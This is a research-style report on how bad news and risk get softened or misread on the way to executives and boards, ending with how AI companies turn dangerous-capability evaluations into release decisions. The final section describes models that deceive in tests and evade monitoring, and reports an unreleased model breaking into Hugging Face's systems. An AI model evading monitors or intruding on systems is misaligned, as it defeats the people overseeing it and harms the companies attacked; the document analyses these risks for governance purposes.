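The differences between the three formats could easily be due to chance, but people who saw a PowerPoint presentation were clearly more likely to accept the offer than those who saw the unrelated video. Yet they did no better on questions about the facts of the case. The researchers were reluctant to conclude much from this, because they had not designed the presentations to teach. The one difference in understanding was that people who watched the unrelated video were more likely than the others to identify the clothing company's ability to meet demand as a reason to reject the offer. The sales pitches may have distracted viewers from a real risk.

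This experiment had no memo condition, and its presenters were trying to sell something rather than report a finding. An earlier study that Moulton and colleagues review is closer to a comparison of a memo with a deck. Rosanna Guadagno and colleagues gave undergraduates the same statistics about a university football recruit as a written summary, printed slides or animated slides on a computer. Students who saw the animated slides tended to rate the player's prospects higher, and there was some evidence that the effect was stronger among those who knew little about football.

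If executives react the same way, a polished deck will influence them most on the subjects they understand least. But the researchers used a single set of slides, so the result may reflect those slides more than slides in general. They also measured how impressed the students were with the player, not whether the students were right.

Most other studies in the review compared PowerPoint lectures with older teaching methods, such as blackboards. Of 28 comparisons of student performance, 17 found no difference, nine favoured PowerPoint and two favoured the older method. Students preferred PowerPoint in 21 of 26 comparisons. These results give little support to Tufte's remark that bullet outlines "can make us stupid", though they are weak evidence either way. In 54 of the 66 studies that Moulton and colleagues checked for flaws, the researchers had studied their own presentations or students.

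A direct test of Amazon's claim would give many writers the same technical report, with a serious flaw buried in it, and randomly assign each to write a memo or a deck. Executives would then read either a memo or a deck for the same amount of time and decide whether to launch. If more memo writers than deck writers mentioned the flaw, writing in sentences had helped them think. If both groups mentioned it equally often but memo readers made better decisions, the sentences had helped the readers.

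Companies could also keep slides and improve them. Wolfe, Reineke and Stump (2026), in *Breaking from PowerPoint's Defaults*, say that established advice on slide design has strong theoretical and empirical support, but that getting presenters to follow it has been hard. To find out what kind of workshop works best, they compared slides by final-year chemistry students across three versions of a course. A company may find it easier to enforce a ban on slides than to teach thousands of employees to design good ones.

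### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling. It exploded six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people aboard. Leaking fuel had reached a pipe at about 400 degrees in a part of the fuselage where the crew could not fight a fire.

Eighteen months earlier, the Ministry of Defence had received a long written safety case for the aircraft. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn it up with a ministry team, and the defence technology company QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) investigated how the safety case had gone wrong in *The Nimrod Review*. In a passage that the London Review of Books quotes, he wrote that the work took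 nearly four years, cost more than £400,000, and was "a lamentable job from start to finish".

The people who prepared the Nimrod safety case assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway", and the work became a "tickbox" exercise, according to the executive summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. They left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech to the oil and gas industry, Haddon-Cave (2013) explained that people trusted the aircraft because it had flown for 30 years. The safety case produced "a large amount of paper" but missed obvious risks.

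Bezos's argument for memos looks weaker after the Nimrod safety case. Its writers had years rather than a week, and they had to set out an argument instead of a list, but they still didn't question a conclusion they already believed. The people who said the aircraft was safe also had the burden of proof, as Thiokol's engineers would have wanted, but they met it only on paper.

Nimrod is not a clean comparison of prose with slides, however, because Haddon-Cave criticised both. He complained that safety had become an exercise in paper, coloured diagrams and PowerPoint, and listed "PowerPoint engineering" among 12 parallels with the loss of Columbia. The safety case would not have met Bezos's standard for a good memo either. Haddon-Cave faulted safety cases for, among other things, excessive length, obscure language and too little input from the people who operate the equipment.

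He recommended that the military rename safety cases "risk cases", a name that at least doesn't presuppose that the system is safe. He said they should be succinct, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand, "document-lite" and home-grown, meaning that an organisation should not outsource its thinking. He also wanted people to keep asking questions such as "What if?" and "Can you show me?", and said he was a great believer in having a "Mr Awkward" at the back of the room.

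### When AI writes the memo

An AI model can now turn a few notes into six pages of fluent prose in a minute or two. This undermines Bezos's argument more directly than Nimrod does. Readers can no longer infer from a clear, well-organised memo that somebody spent days working out how its ideas fitted together, as they reasonably could in 2004, because the author may only have approved a draft.

Suppose the battery manager gives a model the three bullet points about overheating and asks for a paragraph. The model might well write that both batteries came from one supplier's batch, "so" the team suspects a manufacturing fault. Tufte complained that bullet points leave out links like that "so", but the model added this one, and the engineers may never have agreed with it. The memo would look better reasoned than the list without containing any more of the engineers' reasoning.

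Directors may also use AI to summarise their papers. If management used AI to write a six-page memo and directors read only a three-bullet summary, neither group has worked through the full document.

AI could also make memos better. A model that has the analyst's full 30-page report could check the manager's page against it and flag that the page no longer mentions the missing test at −20 °C. It could do this for every paper in a board pack, which no company secretary has time to do. If it had only the manager's page, it could improve the wording but could not detect the omission.

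AI threatens the discussion after the reading less than any other part of Amazon's practice, provided the author has to answer without help. If an executive asked the battery manager why the team suspects the supplier, a manager who had worked through the evidence would say that the suspicion is based on two batteries, while one who had only approved a draft would probably have to look up the answer.

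## How staff soften bad news for their superiors

A manager who wants to hide a problem can do so on a slide or in a memo. The economic theory of coarse messages attributes this to what the manager stands to gain, but psychologists have found that people also withhold bad news when they have nothing to gain by doing so.

### The mum effect

Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser published the classic experiment in 1970. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, participants thought they were there to compare deodorants and heard that a man named Glenn Lester should phone home at once for very good or very bad news. Lester, who was working with the experimenters, then walked in.

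*Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes an experiment in which 35 of 36 participants told the recipient of a message that he had one. Only 26% of those with bad news told him it was bad, even after he asked whether they knew anything else about the call, while 82% of those with good news told him it was good. Rosen and Tesser called this reluctance to pass on bad news the mum effect.

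In a 1972 follow-up, participants met either the person the news concerned or a bystander. All of them told the person when the news was good, but only half did when it was bad. When they met a bystander, 85% said whether the news was good or bad. If companies work the same way, other employees will hear about a failing project before the executive responsible for it does.

Researchers disagree about why people are reluctant to give bad news. Charles Bond and Evan Anderson had participants give people their test results. Participants took longer to deliver bad results than good ones, but only when they thought they were visible to the test-taker. This suggests that people mainly worry about how they appear to others. But *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* describes experiments in five European cities in which researchers left postcards on public transport for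 strangers to find. When the message was important, people in every city except Madrid returned more of the cards with good news than of those with bad news, although the recipient would never see who had returned them.

These participants were mostly passing personal news to strangers, and they had no duty to do so. Head and colleagues instead asked 35 students to play middle managers who had to tell their staff about budget decisions. The students delivered bad news face to face more often than by memo or telephone. If managers also do this when reporting upwards, some of the worst news will never appear in a board pack.

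### What subordinates leave out

In 1974 Charles O'Reilly and Karlene Roberts had people play managers in a personnel department and measured how much information they passed to their superior. David Boyles and Harvey Wicker ran two similar experiments in 1977, set in research and development projects. In both studies, independent judges had marked the important items beforehand. Barndt (1981), in *Upward communication filtering in the project management environment*, compares the results:

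| Share passed to the superior | O'Reilly and Roberts | Boyles and Wicker, first experiment | Boyles and Wicker, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 73% | 54% | 65% |
| Important items | 72% | 63% | 77% |

Some filtering is useful, since a superior can't read everything. But the managers in O'Reilly and Roberts's study dropped important items about as often as other items. The participants in Boyles and Wicker's study were more selective. Based on Barndt's figures, they passed on only about a third of the unimportant items but still left out 23% to 37% of the important ones.

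Each experiment covered a single step in a hierarchy. The battery finding passed through four steps, from the engineers to the board paper. If staff passed on 72% of important items at each step, only 27% would reach the board. That is a rough guess, because an item striking enough to get through the first step may also be more likely to get through the next.

Subordinates who trusted their superior communicated more openly and accurately in all four studies of trust that Barndt reviews. The evidence on ambition is mixed. Two early studies found that ambitious subordinates distorted information more, but O'Reilly found only weak support for this in 1978, and a study of four organisations also concluded that ambition mattered little.

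### How many status reports are biased?

Software projects are a good place to study softened news because managers report on them regularly, often with a green, yellow or red rating. *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* (Snow and Keil, 2002) distinguishes two reasons a report might be wrong. A manager can misjudge the project (error) or slant the report away from what they believe (bias).

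In the most widely quoted estimate, from a 2007 paper by Andrew Snow, Mark Keil and Linda Wallace, managers bias 60% of status reports, and the bias is about twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. That would make roughly 40% of reports too optimistic, 20% too pessimistic and 40% unbiased.

Error and bias together could keep executives from hearing about many troubled projects, even if most managers were honest. Suppose managers fail to notice 20% of troubled projects and give a green rating to 40% of those they do notice. Executives would then hear about only 48% of the troubled projects (0.8 × 0.6). The 20% error rate is invented, and an optimistic report may only turn red into yellow.

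The 60% figure is best read as an informed estimate for risky software projects. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (2014), an MIT Sloan Management Review article that Keil later co-wrote, says the researchers got the figure by reviewing the records of 56 experienced project managers, which sounds like a count of biased reports. But *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) says the work grew out of a simulation model, based on the opinions of a few risk experts and a sample of 56 managers, and applies the figure to high-risk projects. It also says that nobody knows exactly how often misreporting happens.

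In a study published in 2009, Charalambos Iacovou, Ronald Thompson and Jeff Smith surveyed a much larger group, 561 project managers, about their own reports and the executives who received them. Managers slanted their reports more when the executive had more power over them, when they trusted the executive less, and when the executive communicated badly. Optimistic slanting made reports worse, and projects with worse reports tended to perform worse.

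These links were statistically significant, but they may still be small. In a sample of 561, a simple correlation of about 0.08 would pass the usual significance test while explaining less than 1% of the variation. The survey also relied on managers to describe their own slanting, their executive and the project's results. A manager who had fallen out with an executive might rate all three badly, which would make the links look stronger than they are. Managers who hide problems from their bosses may also not admit it to researchers.

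Smith, Thompson and Iacovou also surveyed about 250 people working on state government projects. Those who described their workplace as self-interested misreported more than those who said people there strictly followed the rules. Unlike O'Reilly, the researchers found that ambitious people misreported more.

Other studies suggest that the problem extends beyond software. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees from a range of industries and found that staying silent about problems was very common, according to the Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Silence and Upward Communication*. Tourish and Robson (2004), in *Critical upward feedback in organisations*, surveyed 146 staff at a health care organisation and found that informal feedback to senior managers was mostly absent, and too positive when it occurred. The senior managers overestimated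 how much feedback they got and would not consider that it might be distorted.

### Why staff soften bad news

Fear of blame is the best-supported reason that staff soften bad news. Nextgov's *The challenge for bosses* (2013) describes an experiment in which team leaders rated members after a discussion. The more a member challenged the majority view, the lower the rating tended to be. *Pitfalls* includes an account from someone who escalated problems in report after report and was then taken to lunch, thanked and let go. People were also less likely to report problems they had caused themselves.

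A tight deadline gives staff a reason to hide delays. Managers on one project that Keil and colleagues studied quietly removed features so that they could deliver on time. But a distant deadline can also discourage reporting. In another experiment covered in *Pitfalls*, people were less likely to report a problem if they thought there was enough time to fix it. A state auditor described the reasoning as "I won't report it this month, I'll report it next month". The executive then hears about the problem when little time is left to act on it.

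There is less evidence about loyalty. *Pitfalls* reports that being able to blame an outside supplier made people in the United States more willing to report bad news, but not people in South Korea. Employees from more collectivist cultures were also more likely to hide bad news for a long time if that gave their team longer to solve the problem. This could be loyalty to colleagues or a wish to save face. Loyalty to the hierarchy can also keep bad news from superiors, as with the NASA engineer who left his e-mail about Columbia unsent because he did not want to jump the chain of command.

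Sometimes people stay quiet because they assume someone else will speak. The Institute for Public Relations summarises three studies, including a survey of 132 employees and an experiment with 163 students, in which people felt less need to raise a problem when their colleagues knew about it too. They were even less likely to speak if those colleagues were closer to the manager.

A message can also become more reassuring without anyone hiding anything. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 45% chance that a fault will delay a launch. The engineer's manager expects the team to fix a third of such faults in time, so reports 30%. The vice-president knows about the same fixes, takes off another third and reports 20%. The chief executive does the same and tells the board 13%. Each adjustment is reasonable on its own, but together they count the same fixes three times, and the board should have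 been told 30%. Promising not to punish bad news would not prevent this, but sending the original estimate up with a list of the adjustments would help.

### What happened when auditors checked the reports

An obvious remedy is a separate reporting line, in which people outside the project check its status and report to someone else. Keil and colleagues studied one in a US state where an independent board could cut off funding for computer projects. They interviewed 95 people, most of them involved in nine projects. When the researchers chose the projects, the board rated eight green, or "routine", and one yellow. The researchers found some misreporting in eight of the nine, including at least seven that the board had rated green.

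Managers on one project reported unfinished work as complete and moved what remained into a "phase 2" and "phase 3" that the auditors did not check. Another project's official manager was a trusted executive, but one of the system's users ran it. On a third, managers reported delays without explaining them, and the agency paid out half the supplier's budget for 10% of the system.

The researchers concluded that auditing could make misreporting worse. Project staff who thought the auditors were unfair told them as little as possible. The auditors took this as a sign of deception or incompetence and asked more questions, which made the staff more defensive. Managers especially resented being questioned in the board's public meetings, which one manager called "public humiliation".

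But auditing did not always backfire. On the project with the unexplained delays, the managers changed how they reported after the auditors threatened an external audit at the agency's expense. On the one project with no misreporting, staff had met the auditors and agreed what the reports should contain. The study also had no unaudited projects for comparison, so it cannot show whether the state would have had better reports without auditors. In contrast, *Biased project status reports* (2009), a survey of 91 professionals who had worked on government systems, found that they were more likely to slant their reports on projects that lacked controls, as well as on large and important ones.

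Even when an independent warning gets through, executives may not act on it. HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, failed when it opened in October 2013. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, an outside consulting firm had given a clear warning that March, and some senior White House officials heard about it in April. Some lawmakers said Congress was still hearing in September that the project was on track. Many of the auditors interviewed for *Pitfalls* also said executives had played down or ignored their reports.

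### Other remedies

Researchers have less evidence on the other common proposals. *Pitfalls* recommends **direct access**, in which executives ask people at several levels about a project instead of accepting one report, but it describes no trial of this. Automation World's *Top Level Oversight Key to Successful Projects* (2010) cites an Economist Intelligence Unit survey in which manufacturers whose project managers reported directly to senior executives were almost twice as likely to finish projects on schedule. But well-run companies may both involve their executives and finish on time, and Iacovou's survey found more slanting when the executive was powerful. An analyst would probably speak more freely to a director who has no say over their next promotion.

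Anonymous channels should reduce the fear of blame. A 2010 study by Keil and others included anonymity among several factors that might affect whether project managers would report a failing project, but trust in their supervisor mattered most. The project was hypothetical, so the study measured what managers said they would do. Anonymity could also make a warning easier to dismiss, because readers don't know whose credibility to judge. In an experiment with 60 students, the reporter's credibility strongly affected whether readers thought bad news was relevant.

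None of these studies of project reporting tested **recorded dissent**, in which a summary must state who disagreed and why. It would have helped the night before the Challenger launch, when Thiokol's fax did not mention that the company's engineers still opposed launching. But it also identifies dissenters to the people who decide promotions, and the team leaders in Nextgov's account gave lower ratings to members who disagreed.

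A leader can also ask for the opposing case. The leader's manner seems to matter too. Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani surveyed more than 300 employees of a public utility and found that those who trusted their supervisor and felt supported distorted what they reported less. Still, Sumanth (2011) argues in *Be Careful What You Ask For* that highly inclusive leaders can lower the quality of what their staff tell them.

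How a leader asks probably matters too. Most of Rosen and Tesser's participants kept the bad news to themselves even when Lester asked if they knew anything else. The state auditors thought project staff were withholding information rather than lying. If so, a vice-president who asks "Any other concerns?" may never hear about the missing battery test, but one who asks "What is the coldest temperature you tested?" probably will.

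## Finding out what executives misunderstand

A vice-president who asks about the coldest battery test can misunderstand even an honest answer. People associate fire with heat, so the vice-president may assume that a battery is safer at −20 °C than at −10 °C. In fact, fast charging in the cold can deposit lithium metal inside a battery and cause a short circuit. The answer did not correct the vice-president's mental model, the picture a person has of how a hazard arises and what would reduce it.

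*Risk Communication* (2001), by Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman, describes the mental models approach, a way to find such misunderstandings. Researchers have mostly used it to write for the public. Morgan and colleagues observe that people who write about risks typically ask technical experts what the audience should hear, then pass the draft around staff or expert committees for approval. Those reviewers may know very little about what the audience believes or needs. A board paper can have the same problem if its author, sponsor and company secretary all approve it without asking a director what they think it means.

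### The five steps

Researchers first ask experts what affects the outcome of a decision and draw the answers as an influence diagram. An arrow links two factors if knowing one should change a prediction of the other. For example, radon is a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into houses and can cause lung cancer. Cracks in the floor affect how much gas gets in, which affects people's exposure, and exposure and smoking both affect the chance of cancer. A homeowner can test for radon and then hire a contractor to reduce it.

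The next step is to interview members of the audience. The radon interviews opened with "Tell me what you know about radon and any risks it poses" (Bostrom, 1994, in *Risk Perception, Communication, and Management*). Interviewers then asked increasingly specific questions about exposure, effects and ways to reduce the risk.

Interviewers start with an open question because a specific one can give away the answer. *Assessing what to address in science communication* (Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom, 2013) describes interviews about smart meters, which utilities were installing so that they could charge more for electricity at peak times. When interviewers asked only what people had heard about the meters, people said they expected feedback on each appliance and tips for saving electricity. Asking about peak prices would have revealed the meters' purpose and hidden this misunderstanding.

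Interviewers should also wait while people search for words. Technical experts find it especially hard not to correct interviewees, so they may not be the best interviewers. Focus groups are a poor substitute for individual interviews because people hold back beliefs that the rest of the group does not share. A company should therefore interview its directors separately.

Ten to 15 interviews are often enough to find the most common beliefs. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* describes an analysis of 60 interviews in which new themes stopped appearing by the 12th. Another study needed 17 interviews, and research across several sites and cultures needed 20 to 40. If 20% of an audience hold a belief, and everyone who holds it mentions it, 12 interviews have a 93% chance of uncovering it. For a belief that 5% hold, the chance is 46%.

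A dozen interviews cannot show how common a belief is, so researchers follow them with a questionnaire. They turn correct and incorrect statements from the interviews into items that a larger group marks as true or false. One item about radon was "Some radon to which people are exposed comes from rotting garbage". Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom suggest also asking how sure people are of each answer, because people who are confidently wrong and people who are right but unsure both need help.

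The fourth step is to draft a message. Because the message is usually too short to correct every mistake, Morgan and colleagues recommend choosing the facts that would change the most people's decisions. Suppose 60% of homeowners hold one false belief and 20% hold another. Correcting the first would change the decisions of a tenth of the people who hold it, while correcting the second would change the decisions of half. The second belief should be corrected first, because that would change the decisions of 10% of all homeowners instead of 6%.

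Finally, researchers test the draft on people like its intended readers. *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff, 2023) explains that the simplest test is to have people say whatever comes to mind as they read. This can reveal passages that readers find unclear or interpret differently from the experts. A larger trial can then compare the new message with the old one.

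Even experienced communicators can misjudge a message if they don't test it. Bostrom describes a handbook in which three leading experts advised managers of chemical plants on how to compare risks. It gave 14 example comparisons, labeled from "very acceptable" to "very unacceptable". Researchers asked four varied groups to judge the examples and found no correlation between the groups' ratings and the experts' labels.

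### What people believed about radon

In the radon interviews, more people mentioned breast cancer than lung cancer:

| What people said about radon | Share of interviewees | How accurate it is |
|---|---|---|
| It causes cancer | 63% | True but vague |
| It affects plants | 58% | No help in deciding what to do |
| It causes breast cancer | 29% | Wrong kind of cancer |
| It comes from garbage | 21% | False |
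| It causes lung cancer | 21% | True and specific |
| Its effects depend on smoking | 21% | True and specific |

These percentages are consistent with a sample of 24, in which 21% is five people. If that was the sample size, the true share among similar people could be anywhere from about 7% to 42%, so the interviews are much better evidence that a belief exists than of how common it is.

The most important mistake was about how long radon lasts. Morgan and Fischhoff report that people thought of it as a lasting contaminant, like toxic waste. But half of any amount of radon decays in about four days, so less than 1% remains after a month. A house recovers once the owner stops more gas from building up. Bostrom found that, in over 30% of the people studied, failing to mention decay appeared to go together with beliefs about contamination.

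Someone who mistakenly thinks that radon ruins a house permanently may see no point in testing for it, and may not want a bad result on record when they sell. Half of the interviewees mentioned no way to reduce radon, even when asked directly. A message that convinced them of the danger without correcting this mistake would probably have frightened them more than it helped. Bostrom (1997) warns in *Risk Perceptions* that incomplete corrections can cause undue worry.

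### How well the new messages worked

The US Environmental Protection Agency already had a brochure, *A Citizen's Guide to Radon*. The first edition, in 1986, aimed to help readers understand the problem and decide whether to act. The 1992 edition aimed to "encourage risk reduction" and told readers to test their homes. The researchers instead started from the interview findings. By their method, a brochure should explain how to detect radon, how people are exposed, what it does to them and how to reduce it, and should correct the beliefs that get in the way.

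*Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, a review based on searches in 2014, covers two tests of the radon brochures. One compared a new brochure with seven others and found it the best structured of the eight, but did not measure what readers learned. The other randomly assigned people to different brochures, and those who read the new material did at least as well as other readers on every measure and better on some.

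*Communicating radon risk effectively* describes a separate trial in which each of 2,300 homeowners on a panel received one of four experimental booklets, the government's guide or a one-page fact sheet. Researchers measured what people learned, whether their sense of the risk matched the radon level in their home, and whether they felt they knew enough to decide. No booklet was clearly best on all three measures, so the trial did not identify a single best format. The fact sheet did poorly on all three, which is a bad sign for one-page board summaries, although directors can ask management questions about a summary, an option the fact sheet didn't give homeowners.

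The review found more than 100 papers that used the mental models approach, but only 12 described writing a message and testing it. All 12 reported some benefit, most often greater knowledge. Only five reported random assignment, and only four tested the message on its intended audience. Researchers also tended to write both the message and the quiz, so people who read their message had an advantage if the quiz covered facts that the comparison message left out.

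Knowledge can also be the wrong thing to measure. In one of the 12 studies, young women watched a video about sexually transmitted diseases or got similar information from a book or brochure. The video group did not score significantly higher on knowledge, but in clinical tests six months later, the other women were twice as likely to have a sexually transmitted disease. The equivalent for a board would be to check whether directors make better decisions after reading a memo, not just whether they can repeat its figures.

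In one study that involved managers, Niewöhner and colleagues wrote one-page information sheets on chemical risks for small electronics and dry-cleaning companies, and tested them on people from those industries. Participants said what they were thinking as they read, then discussed the sheets in groups of two to four. The researchers also mailed surveys, but only 7% to 12% came back. They suspected that managers with thin profit margins spent little on safety and were reluctant to answer questions about it. The managers who replied may therefore have been more interested in safety than most, so the survey could have missed the people with the worst misunderstandings.

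### Illustration: releasing an AI model

In this invented example, an AI company is about to release a model, and its executives worry that a criminal could use it to break into a hospital's computer network. Testers had the model attack 40 simulated networks, with one hour for each and no hacking tools, and it broke into none of them. The company will limit the model to vetted customers if the model can break into more than 10% of such networks.

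The influence diagram has two branches, both starting from the model's ability:

> **Evidence:** model's ability → test score ← time and tools that the testers allowed
>
> **Harm:** model's ability → what a criminal can do with it → break-in → harm to patients

The company's safeguards and the criminal's skill also affect what the criminal can do, and the hospital's defences affect whether there is a break-in. The test score is only evidence of the model's ability and does not affect patients. A low score can mean either that the model is weak or that the test was too short.

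An executive could misread the result in several ways:

| Possible misreading | Correction | Would it change the release? |
|---|---|---|
| "It failed all 40 times, so it can't do it" | The previous model also scored 0 at first, then broke into 9 of 40 networks when it had a day and free hacking tools | Yes, because 9 of 40 is 22.5%, well over the limit |
| "None out of 40 means the chance is zero" | In one-hour tests, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7% | No, because 7% is under the limit |
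| "They were testing whether it would attack a hospital by itself" | They told it to attack and measured whether it could | No, because the limit is about ability |

If the summary has room for only one correction, it should be the first:

> The model broke into none of the 40 networks, but we gave it only an hour and no hacking tools. With a day and free tools, our previous model went from 0 networks to 9, enough to require restrictions. We have not run the longer test on this model, and doing so would take three days.

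An executive who had planned to release the model to everyone on Monday would now have a reason to wait until Thursday, or to start with vetted customers. This correction is a better use of the space than correcting the second misreading, even though the second is a more obvious statistical mistake. With 400 one-hour tests and no break-ins, the 7% would fall below 1%, but the company would still not know what the model could do in a day. Wilson and colleagues similarly distinguish random variation, which always remains, from a lack of knowledge, which further work can reduce.

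The list of misreadings is a guess, and the chemical handbook shows how badly experts can guess. Before explaining anything, a real company should ask a few executives an open question, such as "What would you conclude from this result about releasing the model?" It could then ask whether they agree with a specific misreading, such as "a model that fails this test cannot do the task". People can later misremember false statements from a quiz as true, so the interviewer should give the right answers at the end.

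The review of mental models studies recommends that future studies also measure how well informed people feel. Asking board members this would be a poor substitute for asking them what a result means, because an executive who takes "the test did not show it" to mean "the model cannot do it" may still feel well informed.

### Using the method with a board

Researchers transcribe each interview, and at least two people independently code what it covers. The book's chapter on *Confirmatory Questionnaires* says that the expense usually rules out more than a modest number of interviews. This matters less for a board, because a company with ten directors could interview all of them and would not need a questionnaire to estimate how common each belief is. The harder part would be getting an hour with every director, and some might resent an interview that feels like an exam.

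An AI company may also have only days between the last test and the release. It could do the interviews between releases, because a director who misreads one test result will probably misread the next in the same way. Before a release, staff would then need only an afternoon to try the new summary on two or three executives from other departments.

None of the 12 messages in the review was for a company's board, and a single company has too few directors to run a convincing trial. Suppose it gave five directors the old summary and five the new one, and one understood the old summary while four understood the new one. Even if the summaries were equally clear, and five of the ten directors would have understood whichever one they read, a random split would favour the new summary by at least this much about 10% of the time. Researchers would need to recruit directors from many companies.

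The method also assumes that experts can agree on the diagram. Bostrom notes that life scientists rate nuclear power as riskier than other scientists do, and that university scientists see more risk in it than those who work as business consultants. AI researchers could similarly disagree about whether a model that fails a long test might still succeed when a determined criminal uses it. If the person drawing the diagram picks one side, the board will never see the dispute, which is another case of uncertainty absorption. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin (2017), in *Informing public perceptions about climate change*, say that a panel on a contested subject should include experts with opposing views and keep their answers confidential, so that they can disagree with their colleagues or employers.

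A director who seems mistaken may know something the experts do not. In Kenya, food safety experts wanted farmers to dip poultry carcasses in disinfectant, and researchers used the method to find out why farmers refused. The experts had not known that consumers were afraid of the chemicals and did not want to buy the treated meat. A director who has run a hospital might know that its staff cannot install security updates for months, which would make a break-in more likely than the testers had assumed.

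## How AI companies turn evaluation results into release recommendations

Before an AI company releases a new model, its staff run evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can or tends to do. They look especially for a few dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Someone must then use the results to recommend whether to release, restrict, delay or withhold the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published documents about how they assess these risks. The documents describe who should receive which report, but give much less detail about what the companies' leaders actually read.

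### From test to decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in each of three areas: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model would significantly increase an existing danger, for example by helping someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. A Critical model could create a new kind of danger. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model and while it is developing a Critical one.

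OpenAI begins testing with automated evaluations. For each one, it sets a score in advance that would suggest the model may have crossed a threshold. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that should affect how a reader interprets them. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by outside experts.

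For models that need safeguards, staff also compile a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, matches each to a safeguard, gives evidence that the safeguards work, and assesses the risk that remains. It should also mention any notable limitations. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest changes.

OpenAI's leadership can reject this advice. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes final decisions within the group. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to hold up a decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision, but the framework does not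 require either to approve a release beforehand.

Advisers who depend on the chief executive for reappointment have a reason to soften bad news, as project managers do when they report to powerful executives. OpenAI partly guards against this by promising to document the reports, the group's decision and its reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the results and the recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. An evaluator could therefore find out if the group had misread a test, and object.

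Critics have found gaps in the framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework does not discuss the details of the capability evaluations, so a director who learns that a model is below High cannot use it to work out what score would have put the model at High. OpenAI also dropped an earlier version's Low and Medium levels because they played no part in its operations. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* argues that these levels helped people think about how models differed. A board would have learned from a rise from Low to Medium that something had changed, even if it required no action.

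OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed a broader approach and would revise the framework, most of which dates back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). At the time, in August 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another model, Astra, looked as if it might be Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI was still using the existing thresholds in September, when *Path to Astra* classified the model as Critical.

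The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, the staff behind this process, in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### Three tiers and a "holistic judgment"

In May 2026 the company published a second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement. The new one sorts models into three tiers for each of three risks. The second row covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons:

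| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Offers the same help as public sources, or material help with known methods | Removes bottlenecks for small groups, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, without human help |
| CBRN weapons | Adds little to a search engine, or gives experts minor help | Gives novices meaningful help to make known biological or chemical threats | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat itself using connected equipment |
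| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks, but less well than experts; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests | Works about as well as an expert; can reliably evade many kinds of detection | Outperforms top experts on most complex projects; monitoring cannot reliably detect evasion |

For the first two risks, Tiers 2 and 3 closely match High and Critical. OpenAI has no scale for harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election. It is still exploring how to assess this risk and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

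OpenAI describes the scales for cyberattacks and weapons as ways to quantify a model's abilities, but the tiers have no numerical cut-offs, so staff have to decide what counts as "meaningful" or "substantial". Tier 1 for weapons includes both a model that finds relevant scientific papers and one that gives step-by-step instructions with specific parameters. A board that saw "Tier 1" for two models in a row could miss a large increase in ability, just as it could miss a large difference between two risks in the same cell of a risk matrix.

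OpenAI considers more than the test score when it chooses a tier. It makes a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which can include expert testing, outside evaluations and doubts about the tests. This is sensible, because a model might fail a task only because the test software crashed. But it is also uncertainty absorption, because a director who sees only the tier can't tell how much the test score counted, or whether a group under less pressure to launch would have chosen differently.

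OpenAI sometimes requires evidence that a model is safe before treating it as safe. It says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. For Astra, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) condenses the company's evaluations and expert assessments into the conclusion that OpenAI "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". Similarly, if staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious monitoring alerts during training or testing is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Before the Challenger launch, by contrast, Thiokol's engineers were asked to prove that launching was unsafe.

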